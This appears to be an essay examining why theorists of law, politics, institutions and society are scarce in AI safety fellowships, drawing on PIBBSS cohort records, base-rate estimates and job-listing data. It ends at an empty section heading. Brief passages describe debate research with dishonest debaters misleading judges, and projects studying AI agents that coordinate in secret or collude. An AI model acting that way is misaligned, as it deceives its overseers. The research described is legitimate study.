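# Why Legal Theorists, Political Economists and Other Social Theorists Are Hard to Recruit into AI Safety Research

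## AI safety research and the theoretical social sciences

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It has two branches. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as they should, which includes deciding how they should act. AI governance is the study and design of the laws, policies and institutions that control how people build and use AI. Some fellowships recruit researchers into the field from other disciplines. After their first summer, in 2022, the organisers of one, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), reported that they had easily attracted philosophers, physicists and brain scientists but had little success attracting theorists of law, politics, economic institutions and society. They called this a missed opportunity.

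*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that machines far more capable than people might cause human extinction. A later agenda for machine-learning researchers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five technical problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in how their designers score them, supervision of work too extensive for people to check, safe exploration, and reliability in conditions unlike those of training. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, also heavily influenced the field, whose founding vocabulary came from philosophy and computer science.

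Alignment has always raised normative questions as well as technical ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Someone has to choose whose intentions, values or norms the system should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides alignment into a normative problem, specifying how AI systems should act, and a technical one, ensuring that they comply.

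The boundaries of governance research are harder to define. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, lists about 400 research questions, some technical and some about institutions. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes a much narrower definition, which covers only the rules and tools a single organisation uses to keep its own use of AI in line with its objectives, legal duties and ethical principles. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers only technical research, not policy. The choice of definition affects any count of who is missing, because a scholar who studies how states might verify a treaty on AI is a safety researcher only if the field includes governance. The wide definition is the only one of much use for thinking about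 recruitment, since a definition limited to engineering would exclude most theorists before anyone had tried to recruit them.

Kolt and colleagues judge that AI regulation has attracted at least as much attention from lawyers, legal scholars and policymakers as internet law did in its early years, and probably more. The shortage that PIBBSS reported is specifically of theorists working on preventing serious harm.

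### Four disciplines

PIBBSS used both "theoretical social sciences" and "conceptual social sciences" to refer to legal and political theory, institutional economics, political economy and analytical sociology. Researchers in these fields build general accounts of rules, power and cooperation, mostly through argument, formal models and historical comparison.

Legal theory, also known as jurisprudence or the philosophy of law, is the study of what law is. Lawyers usually want to know what the law requires on some point in some jurisdiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) calls those local questions, whereas legal theorists look for characteristics that law has wherever it exists. They usually propose an account of what makes a rule a legal rule, then look for cases it cannot explain. In 1832, John Austin held that laws are the commands of a sovereign who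 can credibly threaten punishment. H. L. A. Hart replied in 1961 that many legal rules are not commands. For example, a rule that sets out what makes a contract valid gives people the power to make contracts, and those who choose not to make one aren't disobeying the rule.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes Hart's distinction between two kinds of rules. Primary rules concern what people must or must not do, while secondary rules concern how to identify primary rules, change them, and settle whether someone has broken one. The most basic secondary rules count as law because officials accept them as worth following, even if no founding document spells them out in full. Legal philosophers still debate Ronald Dworkin's objection that judges also decide cases on principles of justice and fairness, and that no social convention of this kind can capture those principles.

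Political theorists ask who may exercise power over others, on what grounds and within what limits. Dryzek, Honig and Phillips (2006), introducing *The Oxford Handbook of Political Theory*, place the field mainly at the humanities end of political science. Its theorists ask, for example, whether citizens ought to obey a government, while a political scientist might explain why they do. *The methodology of political theory* (List and Valentini, 2016) reviews the methods of the field's analytic branch, including the analysis of political concepts and reflective equilibrium. In reflective equilibrium, the theorist tests a principle against considered judgements about particular cases, revises whichever looks weaker, and repeats this until the principle and the judgements agree.

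Legitimacy, the right to make a decision as distinct from the power to enforce it, is among political philosophy's oldest ideas. People who disagree about whether an act is morally right can often agree on a procedure for deciding whether it is lawful, and much democratic theory examines what makes such a procedure acceptable to those who lose. The boundary between political philosophy and legal theory is unclear. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Law* classes the proper interpretation of the US Constitution as political philosophy, but the analysis of legal interpretation in general as legal philosophy.

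Institutional economists study how rules help explain why some economies prosper and others do not. In *Institutions*, Douglass North (1991) defined institutions as the constraints people devise to structure their dealings with one another. These can be formal, such as constitutions and property rights, or informal, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. He defined them more briefly in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* as "the rules of the game in a society". Institutions matter because making, monitoring and enforcing agreements takes resources, which economists call transaction costs. North cites an estimate from his work with John Wallis that transaction costs passing through markets rose from 25 percent of US gross national product in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970.

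The method combines economic history with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Cooperation comes easily when a few people deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's record, but it is hard to sustain among large numbers of strangers who deal once. A medieval merchant who stayed home and shipped his goods abroad could not watch the man who sold them. He faced a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe or instruct them. Many merchants sent relatives. Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean relied on close community ties to learn who had cheated and to shun him together.

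Political economy, as used here, studies who makes economic rules and what makes the rule-makers follow them. North gives the example of capital markets, which cannot develop where a ruler can seize assets at will. England overcame that obstacle after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made Parliament supreme over the crown.

Analytical sociology studies how individuals' actions bring about large social outcomes. Its practitioners look for the mechanism that links a social cause to a social effect, and they often simulate that mechanism on a computer to see whether the expected pattern appears. Manzo (2011) reports in *On Analytical sociology* that, according to Peter Hedström and Peter Bearman, every such model should refer to actors, their properties, their actions and their relations to one another.

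The classic idea is a diagram called Coleman's boat, after the sociologist James Coleman. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, reads it as a tool that makes the sociologist explain how a change in social conditions affects people, how their behaviour changes as a result, and how those changes in behaviour produce a new social outcome. Coleman applied it to Max Weber's thesis that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that these values changed how they worked and traded, and that their conduct helped create a capitalist economy. Coleman complained that Weber had almost nothing to say about the last step, which is rarely a matter of just adding up what individuals do.

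Sociologists disagree about how far the scheme commits them to explanations based on individuals. *Key premises of analytical sociology* (2023) describes the school as explaining social outcomes by the actions of individuals. Ylikoski points out that Coleman let firms and other organisations fill the actor's place in the diagram. On that reading, an AI system could fill it too.

### One broken promise

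An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by carrying out complex tasks, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Suppose a food wholesaler puts one in charge of purchasing and tells it to cut costs by a tenth. The wholesaler buys its boxes from a small local firm. Two years ago, the purchasing manager, who has since retired, promised the firm that orders would continue if it bought a machine for a new size of box. The firm borrowed money to buy the machine, but nobody wrote the promise down. The written contract allows either side to withdraw on thirty days' notice. The agent finds a cheaper supplier, gives the required notice and meets its target. Although this complies with the contract, it breaks a promise that people at both firms would have recognised.

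Alignment researchers call this goal misspecification, meaning that the objective was an imperfect proxy for what the people who set it wanted. The diagnosis is correct, but it leaves open which unwritten obligations the agent should have honoured and how anyone could have known them.

A legal theorist would ask whether the assurance bound the firm, and what would make it binding. For a follower of Hart, the answer depends on what officials in that legal system accept as a source of obligation. The firm broke a legal duty through its agent if the courts there enforce spoken assurances on which someone has relied, and otherwise it broke a custom. A follower of Dworkin would doubt that any list of accepted rules could settle the point, because a judge must find the reading of commercial practice that fits past decisions and justifies them morally. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law, which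 governs people who act on behalf of others, limits an employee's authority and sometimes obliges her to ask for clarification before acting. A legal theorist would also ask what would have to happen for an AI agent to come under the same duty.

A political theorist would ask who had the standing to decide that a saving should outweigh the promise. The wholesaler's owners gave the instruction, and the company that trained the underlying model decided how literally the agent would take it. A legislature could have set limits for both but did not. Kolt and colleagues observe that most current alignment techniques train systems to comply with policies that companies write or to satisfy individual users' preferences. The box maker bears the loss but is neither the company nor the user.

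An institutional economist would start with the fact that nobody wrote the promise down. Writing a contract that covers every situation is expensive, so firms sign incomplete contracts and rely on reputation for the rest. This worked while the old manager expected to deal with the box maker again and to meet its owner in town. An agent that can compare thousands of suppliers in an afternoon, and that is not harmed by a bad reputation, weakens the conditions under which North expected cooperation to last. The economist would ask what could replace those conditions at a tolerable cost, such as longer contracts, a deposit, or liability for the wholesaler. A political economist would also ask which firms profit from the present rules and whether they could block a change.

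The analytical sociologist wants to know what happens once hundreds of wholesalers install similar agents. Box makers learn that they can no longer rely on assurances. Some then refuse to invest without a written guarantee, and others sell their businesses. The trade might end up with more lawyers or with fewer small suppliers. The outcome is hard to predict from one broken promise because it depends partly on how fast the news travels and who hears it from whom.

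People in neighbouring disciplines would treat the case differently. A commercial lawyer acting for the box maker would look up the local cases and estimate what a claim was worth. An experimental social scientist, such as a psychologist or behavioural economist, might give the same instruction to two hundred purchasing managers and count how many kept the promise. Ylikoski places explanations that go only from a person's state of mind to their behaviour mainly outside sociology. A policy analyst would compare possible government measures, perhaps a requirement that a human approve the end of any long-standing contract, and set out the cost of each. AI safety research can use all of this work, and many people do more than one kind. But a programme that recruited a litigator, a psychologist and a policy analyst would still lack the theorists whom PIBBSS had missed.

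### Where recruitment can fail

Theorists may be hard to recruit at any of five stages. They have to hear of the field, decide to apply, gain admission, produce work in it and stay. A political theorist who has never heard of an AI safety fellowship and one who read the announcement but decided not to apply are both missing from the list of applicants, for different reasons. Advertising might reach the first but would not help recruit the second.

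Selection can also turn away theorists who do apply, for instance because no available mentor knows their subject. PIBBSS asked some of its applicants to complete a work task and then interviewed some of those. But its organisers judged their reach from the applicant pool, so the shortfall they described arose before selection, because people had not heard of the programme or had not applied.

A theorist who gets in may produce nothing that safety researchers read, or may produce something good and then go back to her old subject. Staying in the field is the hardest of the five to observe, because a legal scholar who leaves the programme and returns to her faculty is still in the field if she keeps writing about alignment.

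Four explanations seem plausible at first, and they apply to different points in this sequence. There may have been too few jobs, fellowships and mentors for people with this training. The field may have framed its questions in ways that made it hard for legal theorists, political theorists, institutional economists and sociologists to apply their methods. Universities may reward scholars for publishing within their own discipline, so that moving into AI safety would hurt their careers. Or theorists may doubt that advanced AI threatens catastrophe, or distrust the people who warn of it.

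## What the fellowship records show

Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. Ammann's PIBBSS biography lists political theory among her research interests. The founders described their idea as a bet that some of what scholars in many disciplines already know about intelligent or complex behaviour, whether in brains, ecosystems, economies or legal systems, would help make advanced AI safe. They also expected the parallels between these systems and AI to fail in places and wanted researchers to watch for that.

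PIBBSS ran its first fellowship in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors, most of whom were experienced alignment researchers. Fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk and then twelve weeks on a research project, for $3,000 a month. The organisers wanted to produce research results and to find people who would stay in the field.

In its main call for applicants, PIBBSS named ten fields, including sociology, political economy and legal theory. A shorter notice, PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, went to a mailing list that seems to have served computational biologists. The organisers kept sociology in that version and dropped political economy and legal theory, which made sense for those readers. In their review of the year, they did not say whether they sent a notice written specifically for any law faculty or network of political theorists.

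In January 2022 PIBBSS extended the application deadline by a week and offered $500 to anyone who referred a successful applicant and $100 for a referral who got as far as an interview. The offer appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. The organisers expected most bounties to go to people who told a friend about the fellowship. Such an offer reaches the friends of people who already read those sites. Those readers probably knew more philosophers and physicists than legal theorists, though nobody measured this. If so, the bounty would have brought in more philosophers and physicists.

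### The first cohort

PIBBSS received 121 applications, set work tasks for about 60 applicants and interviewed about 40. Twenty people, roughly one in six applicants, accepted places. The organisers had expected to take five to fifteen fellows. They later gave approximate numbers for the fellows' backgrounds and separately ranked disciplines by how well the programme had attracted applicants from them.

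| Background | Fellows (approximate) | Organisers' judgement of the applicant pool |
|---|---|---|
| Formal philosophy and philosophy of science | 5 | Particularly good |
| Physics, complex systems and network theory | 4 | Particularly good |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 | Particularly good |
| Biology, including evolutionary biology and genomics | 3 | Acceptable, not great |
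| Economics | 2 | Weak for institutional economics and political economy; no verdict on the rest |
| Computational social science | 1 | Acceptable, not great |
| Chemistry | 1 | No verdict |
| Legal theory, political theory, analytical sociology | None listed | Weak |

The three strongest groups supplied 13 of the 20 fellows. The organisers did not say what kind of economics the two economists practised, so it is unclear whether either was a theorist of institutions.

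They mentioned the shortfall three times. In a summary near the start of their review, they noted that outreach to these disciplines had important room for improvement. In an account of what they had learned about recruitment and again in a list of failures, they attributed the shortfall to their own performance, saying they had "underperformed at attracting" these people. They did not report that theorists had turned them down, or had applied and proved unsuitable. Their plans also did little to address the problem. The main improvements they proposed for 2023, none of which would have brought in a political theorist, were more help with written work, better teaching of machine learning, and more care about accepting fellows with competing commitments.

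Fourteen of the 20 fellows had come across AI risk before they joined. Four of them had engaged with technical discussion of it, and ten knew of the subject but had not followed that discussion. The other six had almost no exposure to it. If philosophers and physicists were more likely than legal theorists to have come across AI risk, an open call would have favoured them even if everyone had read it. This remains a guess, because the organisers published no such figures for the other 101 applicants.

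The fellows' projects were skewed in the same way as their backgrounds. About five fellows worked on agent foundations, the attempt to clarify what it means to have goals and pursue them. Another five or so applied ideas from other sciences to the machine-learning systems of the time, and about four studied how alignment problems arise in complex systems made of many interacting parts. The remaining six were split evenly among digital minds, the ethics of machine learning, and applied experiments. The organisers had no separate category for law or political institutions. However, they thought the work on complex systems might inform AI governance, and "social and economic coordination" was one of six research themes they drew from conversations with mentors.

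The organisers thought the summer went well for those who came. They judged that between six and ten fellows had made interesting progress, and that the programme had made a real difference to what 12 fellows went on to do. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as the alternatives. The organisers had an interest in reporting success, because they were applying for money to run the programme again. This makes their admission about theorists more credible, since they had no obvious reason to invent a failure.

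### The later cohorts

Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who led the organisation's operations, ran the second fellowship between June and September 2023. Their *Retrospective* reports 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The typical fellow was finishing or had recently finished a doctorate, and had about three years more research experience than the typical fellow the year before. Most of the work again concerned natural systems. Ammann and Nešić still believed that social systems had lessons to offer, but wrote that "it just so happens that we've gained more traction" in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory.

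What the first fellows did next may partly explain this pattern. One of them organised a workshop on AI risk at the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in computer models and other artificial systems. Three others began writing an introduction to AI risk for natural scientists, especially physicists and biologists. Both efforts gave the programme a new way to reach scientists like the ones it already had. No legal or political theorists were listed in the first cohort, so nobody was in a position to do the same in those disciplines. When PIBBSS advertised the 2023 round, it described the first fellows as coming from computational neuroscience, evolutionary biology, complex systems and the humanities, without mentioning the economists.

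The second cohort did include a law professor, Gabriel Weil, who wrote about tort liability for catastrophic AI risk. Another fellow, Ninell Oldenburg, worked on a question familiar to institutional economists. As Nora and Dusan describe it, she built a simulated world whose inhabitants assume that the people around them share a set of rules, but have to infer those rules by watching who complies. Oldenburg then tested whether agents who started with different beliefs would settle on a stable set of common rules, including norms about property. Her results appeared in 2024 at a conference on multi-agent computer systems. A project can therefore be about institutions but use methods from AI research, so counting projects by subject will tend to make the theoretical social sciences look better represented than counting the people trained in them.

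PIBBSS held its third fellowship in London in the summer of 2024 and published a list of the 12 fellows and their projects, in most cases without the fellows' home disciplines. Three projects were in mathematics or the statistical theory of learning, another three measured or constrained the behaviour of language models, two drew on neuroscience or the study of emergence, and two were about the philosophy of mind and agency. One fellow was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety.

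The remaining project was closest to the theorists' own work. Aron Vallinder studied whether indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known for helping others, can evolve among language models. North thought trade among medieval merchants depended on this kind of reputation. But nobody on the list worked on law, political authority or the design of institutions.

By then the organisers' priorities had also shifted slightly. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post by a donor, Ammann said she had not been entirely satisfied with the programme's research output in its first two years. She had come to want theories that researchers could test against real systems, and thought 10 to 15 percent of a cohort should do experimental machine learning. The donor worried that the organisation was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.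 Lucas Teixeira, Ammann's successor as head of research, replied that new conceptual work remained its central purpose. Whether or not it was drifting, a preference for theories that can be tested on present-day models will favour a statistician over a scholar of constitutional authority. The 2024 list therefore reflects the organisers' preferences as well as the interests of potential recruits.

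Money also limited the number of fellows. PIBBSS put the cost of an additional fellow at about $30,000 for three months, and in 2024 it cut the closing retreat to save money. The budget was larger the following year. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three grants totalling $1,686,290, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

When PIBBSS advertised its 2025 round, it gave evolutionary biology, neuroscience and dynamical systems theory as examples of relevant fields, and added mathematics, philosophy and engineering. It also invited people who study social systems, but didn't mention law, politics or economics. That January, however, it added a track on cooperation in AI systems, a topic political economists have plenty to say about.

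The theorists' subjects reappeared in the invitations for 2026. The organisation, now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), listed economics and political theory among the fields it wanted for that summer. For a further fellowship in Cape Town, running from November 2026 to February 2027, PIBBSS asked for political and economic theorists, along with ecologists, linguists, media scholars and people from the humanities. That list omits legal theory, one of the ten fields in 2022, but the organisers said the list was not exhaustive.

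These calls indicate whom the organisers wanted, but not who came. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total, and by mid-2026 the programme counted more than 73 alumni. Its announcements mention where alumni have gone to work, such as AI companies, universities and the British government's AI Security Institute, but don't mention which disciplines they came from.

Lawfare's contributor biography *Joel Christoph* lists PIBBSS among the places where Christoph has done research. He is completing a doctorate in economics, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Joel Naoki Christoph*. He works on international cooperation and on mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. This work is close to institutional economics, so the programme has reached at least one researcher of the kind it said it was missing.

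### How surprising is the shortfall?

The organisers' ranking is a judgement that nobody outside the programme can check, because they published the total number of applicants but no count by discipline, and did not say how many legal theorists would have satisfied them. "Underperformed" could mean that none applied, or that four applied when they had hoped for fifteen. The ranking still deserves some weight because the organisers had read the applications.

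A base-rate comparison can at least show how much we could learn from the published numbers. Suppose that theorists of law, politics, institutions and society made up a share *p* of the researchers PIBBSS might have attracted, and that the programme drew people from this pool at random. The chance that a group of *n* people contains no theorists is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for the 20 fellows and the 121 applicants of 2022.

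| Assumed share of theorists in the pool | Expected among 20 fellows | Chance of none among 20 | Expected among 121 applicants | Chance of none among 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 67% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% | 12 | Below 0.001% |
| 15% | 3 | 4% | 18 | Below 0.001% |

The list of fellows is almost useless as evidence. If theorists made up 5 percent of the pool, a cohort of 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time by chance. Their share would have to reach about 14 percent before the chance of a cohort without theorists fell to 5 percent. Pooling the first three cohorts does not help much. With a 5 percent share, 50 fellows would include two or three theorists on average, but the chance of one or none would still be 28 percent.

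The applicants are far more informative than the fellows. If theorists made up even 3 percent of the pool, their absence among 121 applicants would be hard to attribute to chance. The organisers based their ranking on the applicants, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than anything an outsider could infer from the fellows. A count of applicants by field would probably settle whether the shortfall was real, but only the programme has the applications.

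The assumed share is the weak point, and official counts of doctorates are a poor source for it. The US government's annual Survey of Earned Doctorates covers research degrees but not the JD, the professional degree that most American law professors hold, so it would miss many legal theorists. It would record analytical sociologists under sociology and institutional economists under economics, where they are a minority. It also counts one country's graduates in one year, while PIBBSS took applicants from several career stages and from outside the United States. Using the full totals for economics, political science and sociology would put the theorists' share much too high and create a large apparent shortfall, mostly because of how the survey groups people.

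Doctorate counts are better suited to comparing whole disciplines. The 2022 cohort had about five philosophers and two economists. If universities train two economists for every philosopher, which probably understates the ratio in the United States, a philosopher was about five times as likely as an economist to end up in the fellowship. Had the two groups been equally likely to join, seven people drawn at random from them would have included two or fewer economists only about 5 percent of the time.

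This result, like the whole finding, should be read with care, because philosophy was the best represented field in the cohort and almost any discipline looks neglected beside it. Philosophers helped to found AI safety research and may be unusually drawn to it. Economists, lawyers and sociologists could be responding to it about as much as chemists or historians do. If so, the high number of philosophers would need more explanation, and the low number of theorists less. The organisers' complaint would still hold, because they wanted theorists for what they know, whether or not theorists came at the same rate as other academics.

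None of these calculations can show whether the missing theorists had not heard of the programme or had decided against applying.

### Other programmes

Rosters from other fellowships, like those from PIBBSS, show only who got in, and selection can change the mix of disciplines considerably. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the donor, who helped run a larger mentorship programme called MATS, explained that MATS chooses scholars to suit the preferences of its established mentors. At PIBBSS, according to Teixeira, a committee helps select summer fellows, but the mentors make the final decision.

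Some people admitted elsewhere are nonetheless working on the theorists' questions. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, the roster of another AI safety fellowship, includes Adam Dionne, a doctoral student in applied physics who has modelled the collective behaviour of ants, cells and centipedes. His project concerned safety frameworks for future AI firms. Designing a firm so that it behaves well is a standard problem in institutional economics.

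Research on cooperation between AI systems shows a similar pattern. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35 percent more than in 2025, for a doctoral fellowship that went to 14 people. One of the new fellows will study the internal circuits that let AI agents coordinate in secret. Another will place decoy agents among working ones to see whether the decoys can draw the others into collusion. Economists have studied collusion between firms for generations, but these two projects use the tools of computer science.

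AI policy fellowships seem to attract a different group of people. *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, the roster of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes Bruna Avellar, a lawyer with a master's degree in law, and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey, a political scientist and economist who had worked in central banking and diplomacy and contributed to the European Union's codes of practice for advanced AI models. A few biographies cannot establish how common such backgrounds are, but they show that people trained in law, politics and economics will join an AI fellowship when the work is policy. They do not show whether any of these fellows would rather have spent the summer studying what makes a rule binding, and a policy fellowship gives them little chance to find out.

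## Whether the field had jobs and mentors for them

Perhaps theorists stayed away because AI safety offered them few jobs, supervisors or invitations. Scholars usually enter a new field because someone in it pays, supervises or invites them. A doctoral student needs a supervisor who can judge her thesis, a recent graduate needs a salary, and a professor with a secure post may need only an invitation from someone who takes her subject seriously. If political theorists got few such offers, their absence is weak evidence of what they think of AI. If this explanation is right, theorists should join the field wherever someone makes them these offers.

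### A call for experimenters

In February 2019, two OpenAI researchers published the field's best-known invitation to social scientists, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). The paper starts with a difficulty in teaching machines what people want. Engineers can ask people many questions about which actions are better, then train a model on the answers. But people have biases, know little about most subjects and can think for only so long, so a model trained on their judgments may learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong.

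One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The judge need not be able to find the answer alone, because each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The method's inventors hoped that the most convincing case would be the honest one. Irving and Askell thought this would depend on the judge. Hearing a debate would improve a good judge's verdicts but might worsen a biased judge's, because the debaters would learn to exploit the bias.

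In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in place of the machines. In their prototype, two players, one honest and one lying, see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Both draw rectangles around what they claim is an ear or a paw, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player won most informal games by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could spoil the test by giving each player fifteen seconds to list details, because people find it hard to lie quickly and a machine might not. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, a layperson followed the whole debate but misunderstood the question and ruled for the liar.

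Irving and Askell wanted colleagues who could design experiments without such flaws. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge debates, whether people who judge well on one subject also do so on others, whether training helps, and whether groups do better than individuals. They listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as relevant fields, and neuroscience and law as adjacent ones. However, they asked for skill in "the careful design of rigorous experiments", which few scholars of constitutional authority or property rights have. The experiments also needed people who could argue dishonestly, and Irving and Askell thought experts in law, politics and philosophy might be better than other experts at building a consistent but misleading argument.

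Irving and Askell also set aside the subject political theorists would most want to discuss, which is how to align an AI system with the values of a group. They wrote mainly about aligning it with one person's values because they thought this was hard enough, though they did not consider groups unimportant. Irving and Askell hoped that where people disagree, a system could find an action that was reasonable whoever was right, or wait while people deliberated further. A political theorist might object that waiting favours whoever benefits from present arrangements, and ask who decides when the deliberation is over. She would have found it hard to apply for a job on the basis of that objection.

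### What became of the hiring

OpenAI sought advice from theorists, but the full-time posts it advertised were for people to run experiments. Its researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati. The company's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), adds that the group kept meeting regularly. Cuéllar is a legal scholar who was then a justice of California's Supreme Court, Levi is a political scientist, and Carugati studies the institutions of ancient Athens. Three years later, PIBBSS would struggle to attract scholars of these kinds.

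*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work that followed in the second half of 2019. The four main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. They first planned to show written debates to large numbers of online workers and compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen only the question, or only one explanation of a right or wrong answer. They gave this up partly because they worried that the workers would rush. They also found that even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably identify the liar. The team turned to testing new rules on physics puzzles, mostly in-house and with hired debaters. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

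Dishonest debaters caused the team problems that a trial lawyer would have recognised. They dodged questions, changed the subject and relied on phrases with two meanings. In a puzzle about melting ice, one debater used "the iceberg" to include the air trapped inside it when that helped the argument, and to exclude the air when it didn't. Barnes and colleagues responded with a form of cross-examination, in which a debater could question separate copies of the opponent that couldn't confer, then show the judge any contradiction. They used computational complexity theory to prove that, in an idealised model, this rule extended debate from problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE) to problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time (NEXP), a class that computer scientists believe is larger.

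Legal scholars have long studied which rules of evidence and procedure bring out the truth. By the end of 2019, the research had moved towards a subject in which some of them were experts, but hiring did not change to match. A later recruitment notice from the team, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, grouped debates between humans with conceptual research in a category that made up 20 percent of the work.

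Other researchers continued the experiments with people. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of them described hiring half of New York University's debating team. Judges who had not read a story answered questions about it significantly better when they heard two debaters than when they heard a single adviser. This research was useful, but it required competitive debaters and people who could run a trial. Language models can now argue in prose, so there is less reason than in 2019 to hire people to stand in for them.

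### Counting the openings

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, had almost exactly the background that Irving and Askell wanted. Gates had run experiments with thousands of participants and worked with computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. After several years of looking for a way to contribute, Gates argued in 2022 that people had read far too much into the title "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". In Gates's view, OpenAI had wanted a few of the best quantitative cognitive scientists, who could program and already understood machine learning. Gates estimated that there were perhaps zero to two such openings a year. An applicant for a similar post at Google DeepMind had told Gates that the early stages of the application covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but not research on human subjects.

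This estimate is one well-placed person's impression, and it is about jobs for experimenters. If there were only one or two of those a year, a political theorist could not have found the slogan very encouraging.

Gates welcomed anyone talented at theoretical work on alignment but would have looked for such people in mathematics, whereas PIBBSS's founders wanted to recruit them from many disciplines. One of Gates's reasons was that few of the best safety researchers had a background in social science. This is weak evidence, because a field that has hired few social theorists will have few distinguished ones, however capable they might have been. Gates also expected better work from people whose main interests were already close to the problem. This is a stronger reason, because a sociologist who must first learn what alignment is has to compete with mathematicians who have thought about it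 for years.

Gates made exceptions for mathematicians and physicists, who could contribute without any background in AI, and perhaps for philosophers and theoretical economists, who study game theory and principal-agent problems. The exception for economists covers part of institutional economics, but Gates expected legal theorists and sociologists to need retraining.

Gates advised most social scientists to consider governance, policy, operations or recruiting other people. They could also study the field itself, for example by surveying AI researchers, but Gates thought perhaps 5 to 20 excellent people were already doing this and doubted there was room for 30 more. Gates told those who moved into governance not to expect to use their training. After nine years studying neuroscience and cognitive science, Gates had stopped using most of it and was confident this was the right decision.

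TJ, the co-founder of PIBBSS, objected that Gates had confused the availability of jobs with the need for the work. An employer who does not know what a legal theorist could do for alignment will not advertise for one, even if the work would be valuable. Gates granted that the field might need a hundred excellent social scientists, whether or not funders would pay for them, but said the advice was about jobs available at the time. Another respondent guessed that universities, governments, companies and the military could together absorb 5,000 or more social science researchers in AI safety over thirty years if money and interest grew. The guess was not based on a list of projects or a budget, so it shows only how much informed people disagreed.

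A third respondent thought that governance research could use the specialist knowledge of economists, legal scholars, sociologists and historians. Gates asked which questions required that training and not just general ability. The respondent suggested studying how the supply of researchers affects technological progress at leading firms, but then agreed that general ability probably mattered more. An employer will struggle to write a job description if a supporter of recruitment can't easily say what the discipline is for. Someone trained in law and computing, who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government, was more positive, saying that sociologists on those teams had been extremely useful. This person said there were opportunities for more sociologists, but that people without contacts struggled to find those opportunities.

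Job advertisements are a less personal measure. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs a job board that many people in AI safety use. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reported an average of 63 AI-related listings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, though the charity had also become better at finding jobs. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers the board's AI safety and security listings from March 2023 to March 2026, using the skills that the charity's staff assigned to each one.

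| Skill | Listings | Share of all listings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Research and policy together | 414 | 11.3% |
| Legal | 44 | 1.2% |
| Legal and research together | 25 | 0.7% |

Only 25 listings in three years called for both legal and research skills, and some of those were probably for practising lawyers. The board has no label for economics, political theory or sociology, though some of the 414 listings that combined research with policy may have suited people from those disciplines. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* concludes that recruiters probably don't need to attract people with legal skills. TJ's objection also applies here, because a count of current vacancies cannot show whether a kind of research that nobody funds yet would be worth funding. The board also leaves out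 jobs that employers fill privately, and its labels record only the main skills for each post.

### Who would supervise a legal theorist?

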